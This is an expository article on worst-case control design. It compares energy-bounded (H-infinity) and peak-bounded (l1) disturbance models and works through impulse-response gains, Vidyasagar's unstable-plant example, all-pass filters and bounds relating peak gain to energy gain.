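# Energy-bounded and peak-bounded disturbances in worst-case design

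## Two ways to bound a disturbance, and the gains that go with them

Control engineering is the design of devices that keep a machine or process near its intended behaviour despite outside influences. Engineers call the machine or process the plant, whether it is an aircraft, a paper mill or the read head of a disk drive. The controller is the rule, today usually a computer program, that turns sensor readings into commands for the plant's motors or valves. Feedback is the loop in which these commands change the plant, the change shows up in the next sensor readings, and those readings lead to new commands. A disturbance is any outside influence on the plant that the engineer cannot set, such as wind, a shifting load or a change in temperature.

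*Feedback Control Theory* (Doyle, Francis and Tannenbaum, 1990) gives the example of the Keck telescope in Hawaii, whose ten-metre mirror consists of 36 hexagonal segments. Sensors in the gaps measure how far neighbouring segments have slipped out of line, and the controller realigns them using three pistons behind each segment. Gravity pulls on the mirror from a new direction as the telescope turns, the air temperature changes during the night, and wind gusts strike the structure. Nobody can specify in advance the force on the segments at a given moment.

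When the disturbance is unknown, an engineer can grade a system by its response to one particular disturbance, its average response over a probability distribution, or its worst response over a set of disturbances (Boyd and Barratt, 1991, *Linear Controller Design*). In worst-case design, the engineer fixes a set of disturbances, finds the largest deviation that any of them can cause with each candidate controller, and picks the controller for which that deviation is smallest. The resulting guarantee requires no probabilities and holds for every disturbance in the set, but not necessarily for others.

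Worst-case design must limit the set of disturbances, because a large enough disturbance can drive any linear system arbitrarily far off course. Designers usually limit either the disturbance's total energy or its size at each instant. H-infinity (H∞) control uses the energy limit. L1 optimal control, which dates from 1986 and is called ℓ1 in discrete time, uses the limit on size.

### The size of a signal

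A disturbance that arrives in steps is a sequence of numbers w(0), w(1), w(2) and so on. A norm is a single number for the size of the whole sequence, and three norms matter here.

- The ℓ2 norm is the square root of w(0)² + w(1)² + w(2)² + …, and its square is the energy of the sequence.
- The ℓ∞ norm is the peak, the largest value of |w(t)| at any step. (If the values creep up towards a ceiling without reaching it, the norm is the ceiling.)
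- The ℓ1 norm is the sum of absolute values, |w(0)| + |w(1)| + |w(2)| + ….

In continuous time, integrals replace the sums and a capital L replaces the ℓ. The squared L2 norm is called the signal's "energy" by convention, but Doyle and colleagues mention one case where the word is literal. If the signal is a current through a one-ohm resistor, the squared norm is the energy that the resistor turns into heat.

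Boyd and Barratt give a physical example for each norm. The peak norm suits an amplifier, which clips as soon as its input exceeds a certain voltage, however briefly. The L2 norm suits a well-insulated coil that warms up during a manoeuvre, because its final temperature rise depends on the integral of the squared current. The L1 norm measures the gas a spacecraft thruster uses, if the signal is the flow through the nozzle.

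Many disturbances have several components, such as wind from two directions. Caverly and Forbes (2026), in *LMI Properties and Applications in Systems, Stability, and Control Theory*, add up the squares of all components at all steps to get the energy, and Boyd and Barratt take the largest component at any time as the peak. If the components have different units, they must be rescaled first, and the scale factors become part of the bound.

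### What each bound lets in

A disturbance is energy-bounded if its squared values, summed over all time, stay below a limit. It is peak-bounded if its size stays below a limit at every instant. The two definitions admit quite different disturbances.

Suppose the energy limit is 100 and the system runs for 1,000 steps. The disturbance can then be a steady push of 0.316, because 1,000 × 0.316² is about 100. It can also be a single blow of 10, or ten blows of 3.16. If we replace the energy limit with a peak limit of 0.316, the steady push is still allowed and can continue forever. A blow of 10 is never allowed, even if the disturbance is zero at every other step.

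| Disturbance | Energy | Peak | Energy limit of 100 | Peak limit of 0.316 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Push of 0.316 for 1,000 steps | 100 | 0.316 | admits | admits |
| Push of 0.316 without end | infinite | 0.316 | excludes | admits |
| Push of 0.01 without end | infinite | 0.01 | excludes | admits |
| Ten blows of 3.16 | 100 | 3.16 | admits | excludes |
| One blow of 10 | 100 | 10 | admits | excludes |

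The push of 0.01 is a thousand times weaker than the blow and stays within the energy limit for a million steps, but over unlimited time its energy grows without bound. It therefore lies outside every energy-bounded set, as does any other signal with positive average power, such as a gentle but constant wind, a steady hum, or the error of a sensor that always reads slightly high.

A disturbance with finite energy must fade, but it never has to stop. For example, the sequence 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4, … never reaches zero, and its energy is about 1.64, although its ℓ1 norm is infinite.

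An energy limit also limits the peak when time moves in steps, but not when time is continuous. With steps, an energy limit of 100 implies a peak limit of 10, because a disturbance of 10 at a single step uses all the energy. In continuous time, a spike can be arbitrarily high if it is narrow enough. An exercise by Doyle and colleagues contains a signal of this kind, which equals 1/t^(1/4) from time 0 to time 1 and zero otherwise. Its energy is 2 and its peak is infinite.

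The better choice of set depends on what the engineer knows about the disturbance. The error from rounding a measurement to the nearest tick of a digital scale never exceeds half a tick, but it never dies away. Boyd and Barratt use it as their example of an "unknown-but-bounded" signal, for which the engineer assumes only a bound on the peak. An energy bound better suits a knock or a passing gust, because its total impact has a plausible limit but its peak height does not.

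### From a single kick to every disturbance

To find the worst disturbance in a set, one needs to know how the system turns a disturbance into an output. For linear systems, this takes little information.

Anderson, Doyle and colleagues (2019), in *System Level Synthesis*, write the plant as a state x that moves from one step to the next under its own dynamics, a control input u and a disturbance w. In one dimension, with constant coefficients,

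x(t+1) = a·x(t) + b·u(t) + w(t).

If the controller sets u(t) = −f·x(t), substitution removes u and leaves

x(t+1) = (a − bf)·x(t) + w(t).

The plant and controller together form one system, the closed loop, which runs from disturbance to state. After a single unit disturbance, with nothing further acting on the system, the state runs through 1, c, c², c³ and so on, where c = a − bf. This sequence is the impulse response. The engineer's choice of f changes c, so choosing a controller means choosing an impulse response, within the limits the plant imposes. Anderson and colleagues build their whole method on this idea and optimise over the closed-loop responses directly.

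Write h(0), h(1), h(2), … for the impulse response of a linear system whose behaviour does not change over time, with one disturbance and one output z. Any disturbance is a string of kicks of various sizes, and their effects add up:

z(t) = h(0)·w(t) + h(1)·w(t−1) + h(2)·w(t−2) + ….

A gain is the largest ratio of output size to input size. Different measures of size give different gains, so the same closed loop has several.

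**Peak gain.** This is the largest ratio of output peak to input peak. Its derivation takes three lines, for a disturbance whose peak is at most M:

1. At any time t, |z(t)| ≤ |h(0)|·|w(t)| + |h(1)|·|w(t−1)| + … ≤ M·(|h(0)| + |h(1)| + …).
2. Choose w(t−k) = +M wherever h(k) is positive and −M wherever it is negative.
3. Every product h(k)·w(t−k) is now M·|h(k)|, so z(t) = M·(|h(0)| + |h(1)| + …), which is the upper limit from line 1.

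The peak gain is therefore the sum of the absolute values of the impulse response, its ℓ1 norm. The worst disturbance stays at full strength, and its signs match those of the impulse response reversed in time. If the impulse response never ends, a disturbance with a definite start can match the signs of only finitely many terms, so the output can come arbitrarily close to the limit without reaching it. Boyd and Barratt add that the peak gain is finite exactly when the system is stable, and that it equals the total amount the output rises and falls after a constant unit input is applied.

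The **energy-to-peak gain** is the largest peak output that a disturbance of unit energy can cause. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, which limits a sum of products by the product of two ℓ2 norms, it equals √(h(0)² + h(1)² + …), the ℓ2 norm of the impulse response. The worst disturbance is again the impulse response reversed in time, but it now keeps the sizes as well as the signs and is scaled to unit energy. It is therefore largest when the peak output is most sensitive to it.

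**Energy gain.** This is the largest ratio of output to input when the ℓ2 norm measures both. A sinusoid that enters a linear system comes out, after the start-up has died away, as a sinusoid of the same frequency with a different amplitude. The amplification at frequency ω is the absolute value of

H(ω) = h(0) + h(1)·e^(−iω) + h(2)·e^(−2iω) + …,

the frequency response. The energy gain is the peak of this curve over all frequencies, and engineers call that number the H∞ norm. To see why, Doyle and colleagues split the energy of a signal into contributions from each frequency. The system multiplies each contribution by the square of its amplification there, so no disturbance can gain more than the peak. A disturbance with nearly all its energy in a narrow band around the worst frequency gains almost that much.

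A small example shows how the three differ. Suppose a unit impulse in the disturbance w produces the outputs 1, 1, −1, and then zero from then on. The output at time t is then w(t) + w(t−1) − w(t−2).

The peak gain is 1 + 1 + 1 = 3, and the disturbance −1, 1, 1 produces an output of 3 at its last step. The energy-to-peak gain is √3, about 1.73, which the same disturbance achieves when scaled by 1/√3 to have an energy of one. The energy gain is √5, about 2.24, at a frequency of one cycle in four steps. The repeating disturbance 1, 1, −1, −1 shows this, since its output settles into 1, 3, −1, −3. Each cycle has an input energy of 4 and an output energy of 20, so the gain is √(20/4) = √5. A finite run of the pattern falls slightly short of this gain because of its ends, but the shortfall shrinks as the run gets longer.

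The remaining pairing combines a bound on the input's peak with a measure of the output's energy. Doyle and colleagues give the gain as infinite for every system that responds to any input. A sinusoid of amplitude 1 satisfies a peak bound of 1, but it goes on forever and so does the output, which therefore has unlimited energy.

Multiplying a gain by the bound on the disturbance gives a bound on the output. Doyle and colleagues consider a sluggish system that needs about ten seconds to follow a change in its input (the transfer function is 1/(10s+1)), and a disturbance with an L2 norm of at most 0.4. The energy-to-peak gain is 1/√20, so the output never exceeds 0.4/√20, or about 0.09. If 0.4 is instead a limit on the peak, the bound on the output is 0.4, because the impulse response is positive throughout and has an area of 1, which makes the peak gain 1. A constant disturbance of 0.4 eventually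 brings the output as close to that bound as one likes. The ratio of the two answers means little, as the two limits of 0.4 measure different things. However, the worst disturbance under the energy bound is a well-timed burst, while under the peak bound, for this system, it is a constant push.

The sign-copying disturbance may be unrealistic. Real wind, for example, does not depend on the impulse response of a telescope mirror, and it cannot reverse instantly from full strength in one direction to full strength in the other. Boyd and Barratt compare two controllers for the same plant, whose closed loops reach about the same peak after a sudden constant command. Under the worst peak-bounded input, one peaks far higher than the other, but the two are nearly equal again when the input's rate of change is also limited. The ranking of two controllers can therefore depend on inputs that may never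 occur. An engineer who knows a limit on the rate of change should use it to restrict the disturbance set, but without that knowledge there is no reason to exclude fast reversals.

### The names

The names in this field are easy to confuse, mainly because some refer to the disturbance and others to the system. The ∞ in H∞ refers to the peak of the frequency response, but H∞ control guards against disturbances bounded in L2. Boyd and Barratt warn that the H∞ norm of a system has a very different meaning from the L∞ norm of a signal. L1 control takes its name from the L1 norm of the impulse response, which is the peak gain, and guards against disturbances bounded in L∞.

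| Gain | Bound on the disturbance | Measure of the output | Other names |
|---|---|---|---|
| Energy gain | ℓ2 | ℓ2 | H∞ norm |
| Peak gain | ℓ∞ | ℓ∞ | ℓ1 norm of the impulse response, peak-to-peak norm |
| Energy-to-peak gain | ℓ2 | ℓ∞ | H2 norm, generalized H2 norm |

Caverly and Forbes use the headings "Peak-to-peak norm" and "generalized H2 norm". The plain H2 norm equals the energy-to-peak gain when the system has one input and one output.

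An L1 adaptive controller estimates unknown properties of the plant while the plant is running, and filters rapid changes out of its commands. The proof that the loop is stable uses an L1 norm, but the method does not look for the controller with the smallest peak gain.

Machine learning researchers use the same norms to bound changes to an input such as an image, where the norms are computed over pixels instead of time steps. In their usage, the norm in an attack's name measures the change itself, so an ℓ1 attack is a change whose absolute values, summed over all pixels, total less than a limit.

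## One unstable plant, two optimal controllers

Researchers worked with both kinds of bound long before H∞ and L1 control were named. Mannini and Rawlings (2026), in *Disturbance Attenuation Regulator I-A*, trace the peak-bounded problem to Bulgakov, who asked in the 1940s how far a system can deviate by a given time if its input is bounded at every step. In the early 1960s, two Soviet authors turned the question into a design problem, Gadzhiev with a bound on the disturbance's total energy and Stikhin with a bound on its size at each step. Progress then stalled for about two decades because the minimax problems were hard to solve even for linear plants.

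### Why Zames bounded the energy, and why Vidyasagar did not

The standard methods of the 1970s, which go back to Wiener, Hopf and Kalman, minimise the mean-square response to a disturbance with a known power spectrum. In *Feedback and Optimal Sensitivity*, Zames (1981) objected that in many practical problems the engineer knows only a set that contains the spectrum. His example is audio design, where the disturbance is often a narrow-band signal somewhere between 20 and 20,000 Hz. He therefore proposed minimising the largest amplification at any frequency, which is the energy gain.

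Zames had a second reason, which concerned errors in the plant model. When two systems run in series, the energy gain of the pair is at most the product of their gains. The mean-square measure lacks this property, which makes it hard to track errors around a feedback loop. Zames claimed only that a minimax description of uncertainty is easier to handle than a mean-square one when systems are connected in series, not that it is more faithful.

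For a stable plant P, Zames rewrote every stabilising controller as a stable filter Q that acts on the difference between the measured output and the output of a model. The disturbance d then reaches the output as (1 − PQ)·d, so a good Q is an approximate inverse of the plant. A physical system cannot respond instantaneously, so PQ falls to zero at very high frequencies and 1 − PQ approaches 1. No Q can therefore bring the maximum gain of 1 − PQ over all frequencies below 1. Zames weighted the frequencies so that the design suppresses disturbances where they matter most and tolerates some amplification elsewhere.

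Zames explicitly solved the case of a plant with a single zero β in the right half-plane. Such a zero typically makes the output first move in the wrong direction after a command, and an exact inverse of the plant would be unstable. With a weight W, the smallest achievable gain is |W(β)|. For the weight a/(s + a), which emphasises frequencies below a, this gain is a/(β + a). With a = 1, it is 0.1 for β = 9 and 0.5 for β = 1. The optimal controller makes the weighted amplification the same at every frequency. He warned that such controllers are very sensitive to errors in the plant model.

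Vidyasagar (1986), in *Optimal rejection of persistent bounded disturbances*, changed both the disturbance set and the measure of the error. His disturbance comes out of a stable filter whose input can be any signal that never exceeds size 1, and he minimised the output's peak magnitude. He wanted rejection that is uniformly good over all time, and an error with small energy can still be large for a moment. He noted that the same theory covers tracking, where the output has to follow a moving command.

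### The plant and its controllers

Vidyasagar's Example 5.1 is small enough to work by hand. In the time domain, the plant is

x_t = 2x_{t−1} − 2u_{t−1}, with measured output y_t = x_t + d_t.

Without control the state x doubles at each step. The disturbance d adds to the output, and the aim is to keep y small. Consider controllers of the form u_t = k·y_t. Substitution gives

x_t = (2 − 2k)·x_{t−1} − 2k·d_{t−1},

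which is stable for any k between 0.5 and 1.5. A unit kick in d at step 0 appears in y at once as 1. It then enters the state through the controller, so y is −2k at the next step, and each later value is 2 − 2k times the one before.

| k | Response of y to a unit kick in d | Energy gain | Peak gain | Energy-to-peak gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 1, −1.5, −0.75, −0.375, … | 2 | 4 | 2 |
| 0.9 | 1, −1.8, −0.36, −0.072, … | 2.5 | 3.25 | 2.09 |
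| 1 | 1, −2, 0, 0, … | 3 | 3 | √5 ≈ 2.24 |

For k = 0.75, the absolute values of the response sum to 1 + 1.5 + 0.75 + … = 4, and the squares also sum to 4, which gives an energy-to-peak gain of 2. For k = 1, the response stops after two steps. Moving k from 0.75 to 1 lowers the peak gain and raises the energy-to-peak gain, so k = 0.9 is a compromise that minimizes neither.

The controller with k = 0.75 is H∞ optimal and the one with k = 1 is ℓ1 optimal. Each is optimal among all linear time-invariant controllers that stabilise the plant, including those with memory.

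### Why no controller can do better

Write s_0, s_1, s_2, … for the response of y to a unit kick in d, and collect the numbers in one function,

S(z) = s_0 + s_1·z + s_2·z² + …,

where z stands for a delay of one step. On the unit circle, |z| = 1, S is the frequency response, so its largest absolute value there is the energy gain. Two constraints limit the choice of S.

The kick reaches y immediately, while a command needs one step to act. Hence s_0 = 1, or S(0) = 1.

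The other constraint comes from the instability. Divide the plant equation by 2^t and add up the steps, starting from rest:

x_t/2^t = −(u_0 + u_1/2 + u_2/4 + … + u_{t−1}/2^{t−1}).

In a stable loop x stays bounded after the kick, so the left side goes to zero and the weighted sum of all commands must be zero. Since u = k·y and k is not zero, the weighted sum of the outputs is also zero: s_0 + s_1/2 + s_2/4 + … = 0, or S(0.5) = 0. The same is true for a controller with memory unless it gives no response to a signal that doubles at each step, and such a controller could not stop the plant from doubling.

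**The peak gain is at least 3.** The constraints require s_1/2 + s_2/4 + s_3/8 + … = −1. No weight in this sum exceeds 1/2, so |s_1| + |s_2| + … is at least 2, and adding |s_0| = 1 gives 3. Only s_1 has weight 1/2, so equality holds only for the response 1, −2, 0, 0, …, which is the response for k = 1.

**The energy gain is at least 2.** This proof uses the maximum modulus principle, which Zames also used for his lower bounds: a function with no poles in a disc cannot be larger in absolute value inside the disc than it gets on the edge. Take the function

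B(z) = (z − 0.5)/(1 − 0.5z),

which is zero at z = 0.5 and has absolute value 1 everywhere on the unit circle. Because S is also zero at 0.5, the quotient S/B has no pole inside the circle. At the centre it equals 1/(−0.5) = −2. Its absolute value must therefore reach 2 somewhere on the circle, and there |S/B| = |S|. Equality holds only if the quotient is −2 everywhere, which gives S(z) = (1 − 2z)/(1 − 0.5z). Expanding this in powers of z produces 1, −1.5, −0.75, …, the response for k = 0.75.

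The same constraints give a lower bound on the energy-to-peak gain. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the squares of s_1, s_2, … must sum to at least 1/(1/4 + 1/16 + 1/64 + …) = 3, so the gain is at least √(1 + 3) = 2. The controller with k = 0.75 also attains this bound. It is therefore optimal for disturbances of bounded energy, whether the engineer wants to limit the output's energy or its peak.

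### The worst inputs

Under a peak bound of 1, the worst disturbance for k = 0.75 is a long run of −1 followed by a single +1. For k = 1, it alternates between +1 and −1. The table shows the output of each loop, starting from rest, for both disturbances.

| Step | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Disturbance: run, then reversal** | −1 | −1 | −1 | −1 | −1 | −1 | +1 |
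| Output for k = 0.75 | −1 | 0.50 | 1.25 | 1.63 | 1.81 | 1.91 | 3.95 |
| Output for k = 1 | −1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| **Disturbance: alternation** | +1 | −1 | +1 | −1 | +1 | −1 | +1 |
| Output for k = 0.75 | 1 | −2.50 | 1.75 | −2.13 | 1.94 | −2.03 | 1.98 |
| Output for k = 1 | 1 | −3 | 3 | −3 | 3 | −3 | 3 |

With k = 0.75, half of the state carries over from each step to the next. A steady disturbance of −1 drives the state close to 3, and when the disturbance reverses, it adds to the state instead of opposing it. After a run of n steps, the output at the reversal is 4 − 3/2^n, so ten steps give about 3.997.

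With k = 1, y_t = d_t − 2d_{t−1}, so disturbances before t−1 have no effect. The controller corrects fully for a disturbance that may already have gone. If the disturbance has changed sign, the correction adds to it and the output can reach 3. This worst case takes only two steps, and a longer disturbance cannot produce a larger output.

With k = 1, a constant disturbance comes out at its original size with the sign reversed, whereas k = 0.75 doubles it. k = 0.75 also doubles the amplitude of a sinusoid of any other frequency, because |S| equals 2 all around the unit circle. The output therefore has exactly four times the energy of any finite-energy disturbance. This controller keeps the worst-case amplification down to 2 by making it the same at every frequency. With k = 1, the amplification rises from 1 for a constant disturbance to 3 for one that changes sign at every step, and it passes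 2 at about one cycle in 4.8 steps.

The long run that does so much damage under a peak bound uses a lot of energy. Ten steps of −1 and one of +1 have an energy of 11. Scaled down to unit energy, this disturbance drives the k = 0.75 loop to only 3.997/√11, or about 1.2, while a better-timed disturbance of unit energy drives it to 2.

Which controller is better depends on what is known about the disturbance. If the disturbance can persist at full size and reverse at any time, k = 1 is better because it guarantees a maximum output of 3, compared with 4 for k = 0.75. If only a limit on the disturbance's total energy is known, k = 0.75 is better because it guarantees a lower maximum output energy. Knowing the disturbance's frequencies can reverse that second choice without any change of norm. If a finite-energy disturbance has only frequencies below one cycle in 4.8 steps, k = 1 amplifies its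 energy less. Zames's weights are a way to build such knowledge into the design.

The gains also assume that the plant starts at rest. Mannini and Rawlings show that if it does not, a linear controller may no longer be optimal, even under an energy bound. They minimise a quadratic cost over a finite number of steps, with a fixed energy budget for the disturbance. The best controller is the usual linear H∞ one inside an ellipsoid around the origin, but outside it is nonlinear and has to solve a small optimisation problem at each step. *Disturbance Attenuation Regulator II* (Mannini and Rawlings, 2026) solves the companion problem, with a separate limit on the disturbance at each step, and the optimal controller is again nonlinear.

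### When one controller wins both contests

Vidyasagar found that for a stable plant with one unstable zero, the same controller is optimal under both the energy bound and the peak bound. Here z is the delay variable, and an unstable zero is a value of z inside the unit circle at which the plant's response is zero.

A small case shows the reason. Suppose the output is

y_t = u_t − 2u_{t−1} + v_t.

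A unit command moves the output y up by 1 immediately and down by 2 a step later, so the plant's response is 1 − 2z, which is zero at z = 0.5. The disturbance v is a filtered version of an arbitrary bounded input w, with v_t = 0.5v_{t−1} + w_t. Without control, y equals v, and the energy gain and the peak gain from w to y are both 2.

Now set u_t = v_t/3. The controller can do this from measurements, by computing u_t = y_t/4 + u_{t−1}/2. The output becomes

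y_t = (4/3)·(v_t − 0.5v_{t−1}) = (4/3)·w_t.

The controller first pushes in the same direction as the disturbance because the larger, delayed effect of its command then opposes it. The remaining effect is a constant multiple of w, so the response to an impulse in w is a single number and all three gains equal 4/3.

No controller does better on energy or on peak. At z = 0.5 commands have no effect, so the response from w to y must equal the filter's value there, 1 + 1/4 + 1/16 + … = 4/3. Neither the largest absolute value on the unit circle nor the sum of absolute coefficients can be smaller than 4/3. When there is only one constraint of this kind, a constant function minimizes both measures. Example 5.1 has two constraints, S(0) = 1 and S(0.5) = 0, and no constant satisfies both. The H∞-optimal response then extends over many steps, which evens out its magnitude across frequencies, while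 the ℓ1-optimal response is as short as possible.

Even in Example 5.1, the conflict disappears if the engineer cares about x instead of y, because k = 1 is then the best controller under either bound. This choice would be natural if d were a sensor error, since the true state would matter rather than the faulty reading. The response of x to a unit kick in d is the earlier response without its initial 1. For k = 1 it is −2 after one step and zero afterwards, so both gains are 2. For k = 0.75 it is −1.5, −0.75, −0.375 and so on, so both gains are 3. Neither gain can be lower than 2, because the response from d to x, divided by z, must equal −2 at z = 0.5.

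When the optima differ, the H∞ design's peak gain can exceed the minimum by a larger ratio than the 4 to 3 seen here. In Vidyasagar's Example 4.2, the H∞ choice has a peak gain of 2.6, while another choice has 1.3552, just over half as much.

### Removing a constant disturbance altogether

Neither k = 0.75 nor k = 1 eliminates a constant disturbance, which engineers often require a controller to do. This requirement adds a third constraint, S(1) = 0, so the coefficients of the response must sum to zero. The new zero lies on the unit circle, the boundary between stable and unstable. Vidyasagar (1991) showed in *Further results on the optimal rejection of persistent bounded disturbances* that when a zero lies there, an optimal controller under a peak bound need not exist.

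The plant of Example 5.1 illustrates the difficulty. The response 1, −2, 0, 0, … sums to −1, so a correction close to +1 has to be added later. The correction changes the weighted sum s_0 + s_1/2 + s_2/4 + …, which must stay at zero, but the change is smaller the later the correction comes. Suppose we add the whole correction at step N and adjust s_1 slightly to keep the weighted sum at zero.

| Step N of the correction | s_1 | s_N | Peak gain |
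|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | −3 | 2 | 6 |
| 5 | −2.067 | 1.067 | 4.133 |
| 10 | −2.002 | 1.002 | 4.004 |

Any stable S that satisfies S(0) = 1 and S(0.5) = 0 corresponds to a stabilising controller, so each of these responses does. The peak gain approaches 4 as the correction moves further into the future. No controller reaches 4, because the correction would have to be postponed forever and the constant disturbance would remain. A designer therefore has to choose a finite N and accept a gain slightly above 4 so that the offset lasts only N steps.

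The extra requirement thus raises the lowest possible peak gain from 3 to 4, but the lower limit for the energy gain stays at 2. This follows from multiplying the response for k = 0.75 by (1 − z)/(1 − ρz), with ρ just below 1. This factor is zero at z = 1 and equals 1 at z = 0, so all three constraints hold. Its absolute value on the circle never exceeds 2/(1 + ρ), which is 1.005 for ρ = 0.99, so the energy gain is at most 2.01. The factor cuts a narrow notch out of the frequency response around zero frequency and leaves the rest almost unchanged. However narrow the notch is, it raises the peak gain, because the slow correction that creates it adds a fixed amount to the sum of absolute values. Vidyasagar proved that, for other plants too, a zero on the stability boundary can raise the optimum for peak-bounded disturbances while leaving the H∞ optimum unchanged.

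## How far a guarantee under one bound carries over to the other

In the worked plant, the H∞-optimal controller had an energy gain of 2 and a peak gain of 4, so an engineer who relied on the energy gain alone would have underestimated the worst peak by half. The gap can be wider for other systems, but it has a limit that depends on the number of states, which is how many numbers a system has to carry from one step to the next.

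### A filter that preserves energy and raises peaks

A filter with a single state shows how the gap arises. For a disturbance w and a constant a between 0 and 1, its output is

y_t = a·y_{t−1} − a·w_t + w_{t−1}.

With z again standing for a one-step delay, the frequency response is (z − a)/(1 − az). On the unit circle 1/z is the complex conjugate of z, so |1 − az| = |1/z − a| = |z − a|, and the response has absolute value 1 at every frequency. Engineers call this an all-pass filter. Its energy gain is 1, and every finite-energy disturbance produces an output with the same energy.

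The response to a unit kick is

−a, 1 − a², a(1 − a²), a²(1 − a²), ….

The series is geometric from the second term on, and those terms sum to (1 − a²)/(1 − a) = 1 + a. Adding the absolute value of the first term gives a peak gain of 1 + 2a, which is 2 for a = 0.5 and 2.8 for a = 0.9. As a approaches 1, the peak gain approaches 3 while the energy gain stays at 1.

The worst disturbance stays at one value for a long time and then switches sign. For a = 0.9, the output settles at 1 while the disturbance is +1 and jumps to 2.8 when the disturbance switches to −1. The H∞-optimal loop of the worked plant, which is this filter with a = 0.5, multiplied by −2, has the same kind of worst disturbance.

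### A limit that grows with the number of states

Boyd and Doyle (1987), in *Comparison of peak and RMS gains for discrete-time systems*, proved that for a system with n states, one input and one output,

peak gain ≤ (2n + 1) × energy gain.

For n = 1, the factor is 3. The all-pass filter can come arbitrarily close to this factor, so no smaller one is valid.

Apkarian and Noll (2023), in *Minimizing Transients via the Kreiss System Norm*, give a short proof of the continuous-time version, which Boyd and Doyle credit to Gohberg and Doyle. The same idea works in steps:

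1. The first term of the impulse response, h(0), is the average of the frequency response over all frequencies. It cannot exceed the energy gain in absolute value.
2. Every later term is a product of two vectors. One describes where a kick has moved the state halfway through the delay, and the other how strongly that state shows up in the output after the remaining half. Applying the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality once to the odd delays and once to the even ones limits the sum of all later terms to 2·(σ₁ + … + σₙ).
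3. The numbers σ₁ to σₙ are the Hankel singular values of the system. The square of the largest, σ₁, is the most energy that the output can still have after a disturbance of unit energy has stopped. This energy is only part of the total output energy, so none of the n numbers can exceed the energy gain.

Adding up gives one energy gain from the first step and at most 2n from the others.

The factor stays sharp for larger n. The peak gain equals the total amount that the output rises and falls after a constant unit input begins. For one all-pass filter with a close to 1, the output jumps to nearly −1 and then climbs slowly to 1, a total movement of almost 3. A second filter in series, with a much slower climb, adds another full swing between −1 and 1, and each further filter does the same if the time scales are far apart. The chain's energy gain is still 1. Two filters with a = 0.9 and a =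 0.999 have a combined peak gain of 4.66, against a limit of 5. A long enough chain makes the ratio of peak gain to energy gain arbitrarily large, so no single factor holds for all systems.

In the other direction nothing is lost. The frequency response is a sum of the terms h(k), each multiplied by a number of absolute value 1, so it can never exceed the sum of their absolute values:

energy gain ≤ peak gain.

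A loop with a peak gain of 3 therefore also has an energy gain of at most 3, whatever its number of states.

The bounds need extra factors for systems with several inputs and outputs. Apkarian and Noll show that with p inputs and m outputs, the peak gain is at most (2n + 1)·√p times the energy gain, and the energy gain is at most √m times the peak gain. The square roots appear because the peak gain measures a vector by its largest component and the energy gain measures it by its Euclidean length. They appear even in systems without dynamics. A device that adds p inputs has a peak gain of p and an energy gain of √p, and one that copies a single input to m outputs has a peak gain of 1 and an energy gain of √m.

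Boyd and Doyle concluded that an H∞-optimal controller cannot have a very large peak gain from disturbance to error. This can be made precise for a single disturbance and a single error. The ℓ1-optimal controller's energy gain is no larger than its own peak gain, and the H∞-optimal controller's energy gain is no larger than the ℓ1-optimal controller's. The H∞-optimal controller's peak gain is therefore at most 2n + 1 times the smallest peak gain that any controller achieves.

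This bound becomes less reassuring as n grows, and n counts every state in the closed loop, including those in the controller and any weighting filters. With one state, the factor of 3 is tolerable, and the actual ratio in the worked plant was only 4 to 3. A plant with 10 states and a controller with 10 more give a factor of 41. With an energy gain of 0.5, the bound then allows a disturbance of size 1 to cause an error of up to 20.5. The true figure may well be far lower, but the engineer has to compute it.

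### Computing the peak gain directly

The obvious method, adding up |h(0)|, |h(1)|, |h(2)| and so on until the terms look small, always gives a sum that is too low. The error can be large for a slow system, because a long tail of small terms can add up to a lot.

*On Computing the Worst-Case Peak Gain of Linear Systems* (Balakrishnan and Boyd, 1992) bounds the tail from above and below. The terms after step N are the impulse response of a second system with the same n states but a different input matrix, so the tail lies between that system's largest Hankel singular value and twice the sum of all its Hankel singular values. The two bounds differ by a factor of at most 2n, and the gap between them shrinks steadily to zero as N grows. A simpler estimate, which sums a geometric series for each mode of the system, can overstate the tail by an arbitrarily large factor.

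To find a large enough N, Balakrishnan and Boyd square the state matrix repeatedly, doubling N each time, until the gap between the two limits is below the chosen tolerance. They then narrow N by halving the interval. The search is fast, but the computer still has to add up the first N terms, and N depends on how slowly the system settles. For the all-pass filter with a = 0.9, the gap falls to 0.01 after 44 terms. With a = 0.999, it takes 4,603 terms, although the filter still has only one state.

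The energy gain is easier to compute than the peak gain. Balakrishnan and Boyd point to methods for the energy gain whose effort depends only on the number of states and the relative accuracy required. For the peak gain, the effort also depends on the system's coefficients, and they knew of no method that avoids this.

### Lasting disturbances and the average error

H∞ control offers a guarantee against a steady wind, even though a steady wind lies outside every energy-bounded set, because the energy gain is also the gain in root-mean-square (RMS) size. The RMS value of a signal is the square root of the long-run average of its squared values, and engineers call its square the average power. It is finite and positive for a constant signal or a hum.

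The argument takes three steps, for a system that starts at rest and has an energy gain of γ:

1. Cut the disturbance off after T steps. What remains has finite energy, so the total energy of its output is at most γ² times its own.
2. The output during the first T steps cannot depend on later disturbances. The cut leaves it unchanged, and the sum of y_t² over those steps is at most γ² times the sum of w_t² over the same steps.
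3. Divide both sums by T and let T grow. The RMS value of the output is at most γ times that of the disturbance.

A sinusoid at the worst frequency attains this ratio, so the two gains are equal. In *Input-output gains of linear periodic discrete-time systems with application to multirate signal processing*, Mirabbasi, Francis and Chen (1996) call this a known fact for systems that do not change over time and prove it for linear systems whose behaviour varies periodically.

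Engineers use H∞ control against persistent disturbances. *H∞ and LQG optimal control for the rejection of persistent disturbances* (1992) reports a Virginia Tech experiment that compared controllers for a steel plate exposed to pure tones and narrow-band vibration. The H∞ controller damped the plate more than either of two LQG controllers, which minimise a mean-square error under an assumed noise model.

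The guarantee limits the RMS value of the error but not its peaks. For example, when the input to the all-pass filter with a = 0.9 is a square wave that switches between +1 and −1 every 100 steps, the output jumps to 2.8 in absolute value at each reversal. It stays above 1 in absolute value for seven steps, then passes through zero and settles at the new value of the disturbance. The small outputs around the zero crossing exactly offset the large ones, so the RMS value of the output is 1, the same as that of the input.

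An RMS limit restricts how often large errors occur. If the RMS error is at most 1, errors above 2 can occur in at most a quarter of all steps in the long run, because more of them would push the average square above 1. In the square-wave example, they occur in three of every hundred steps.

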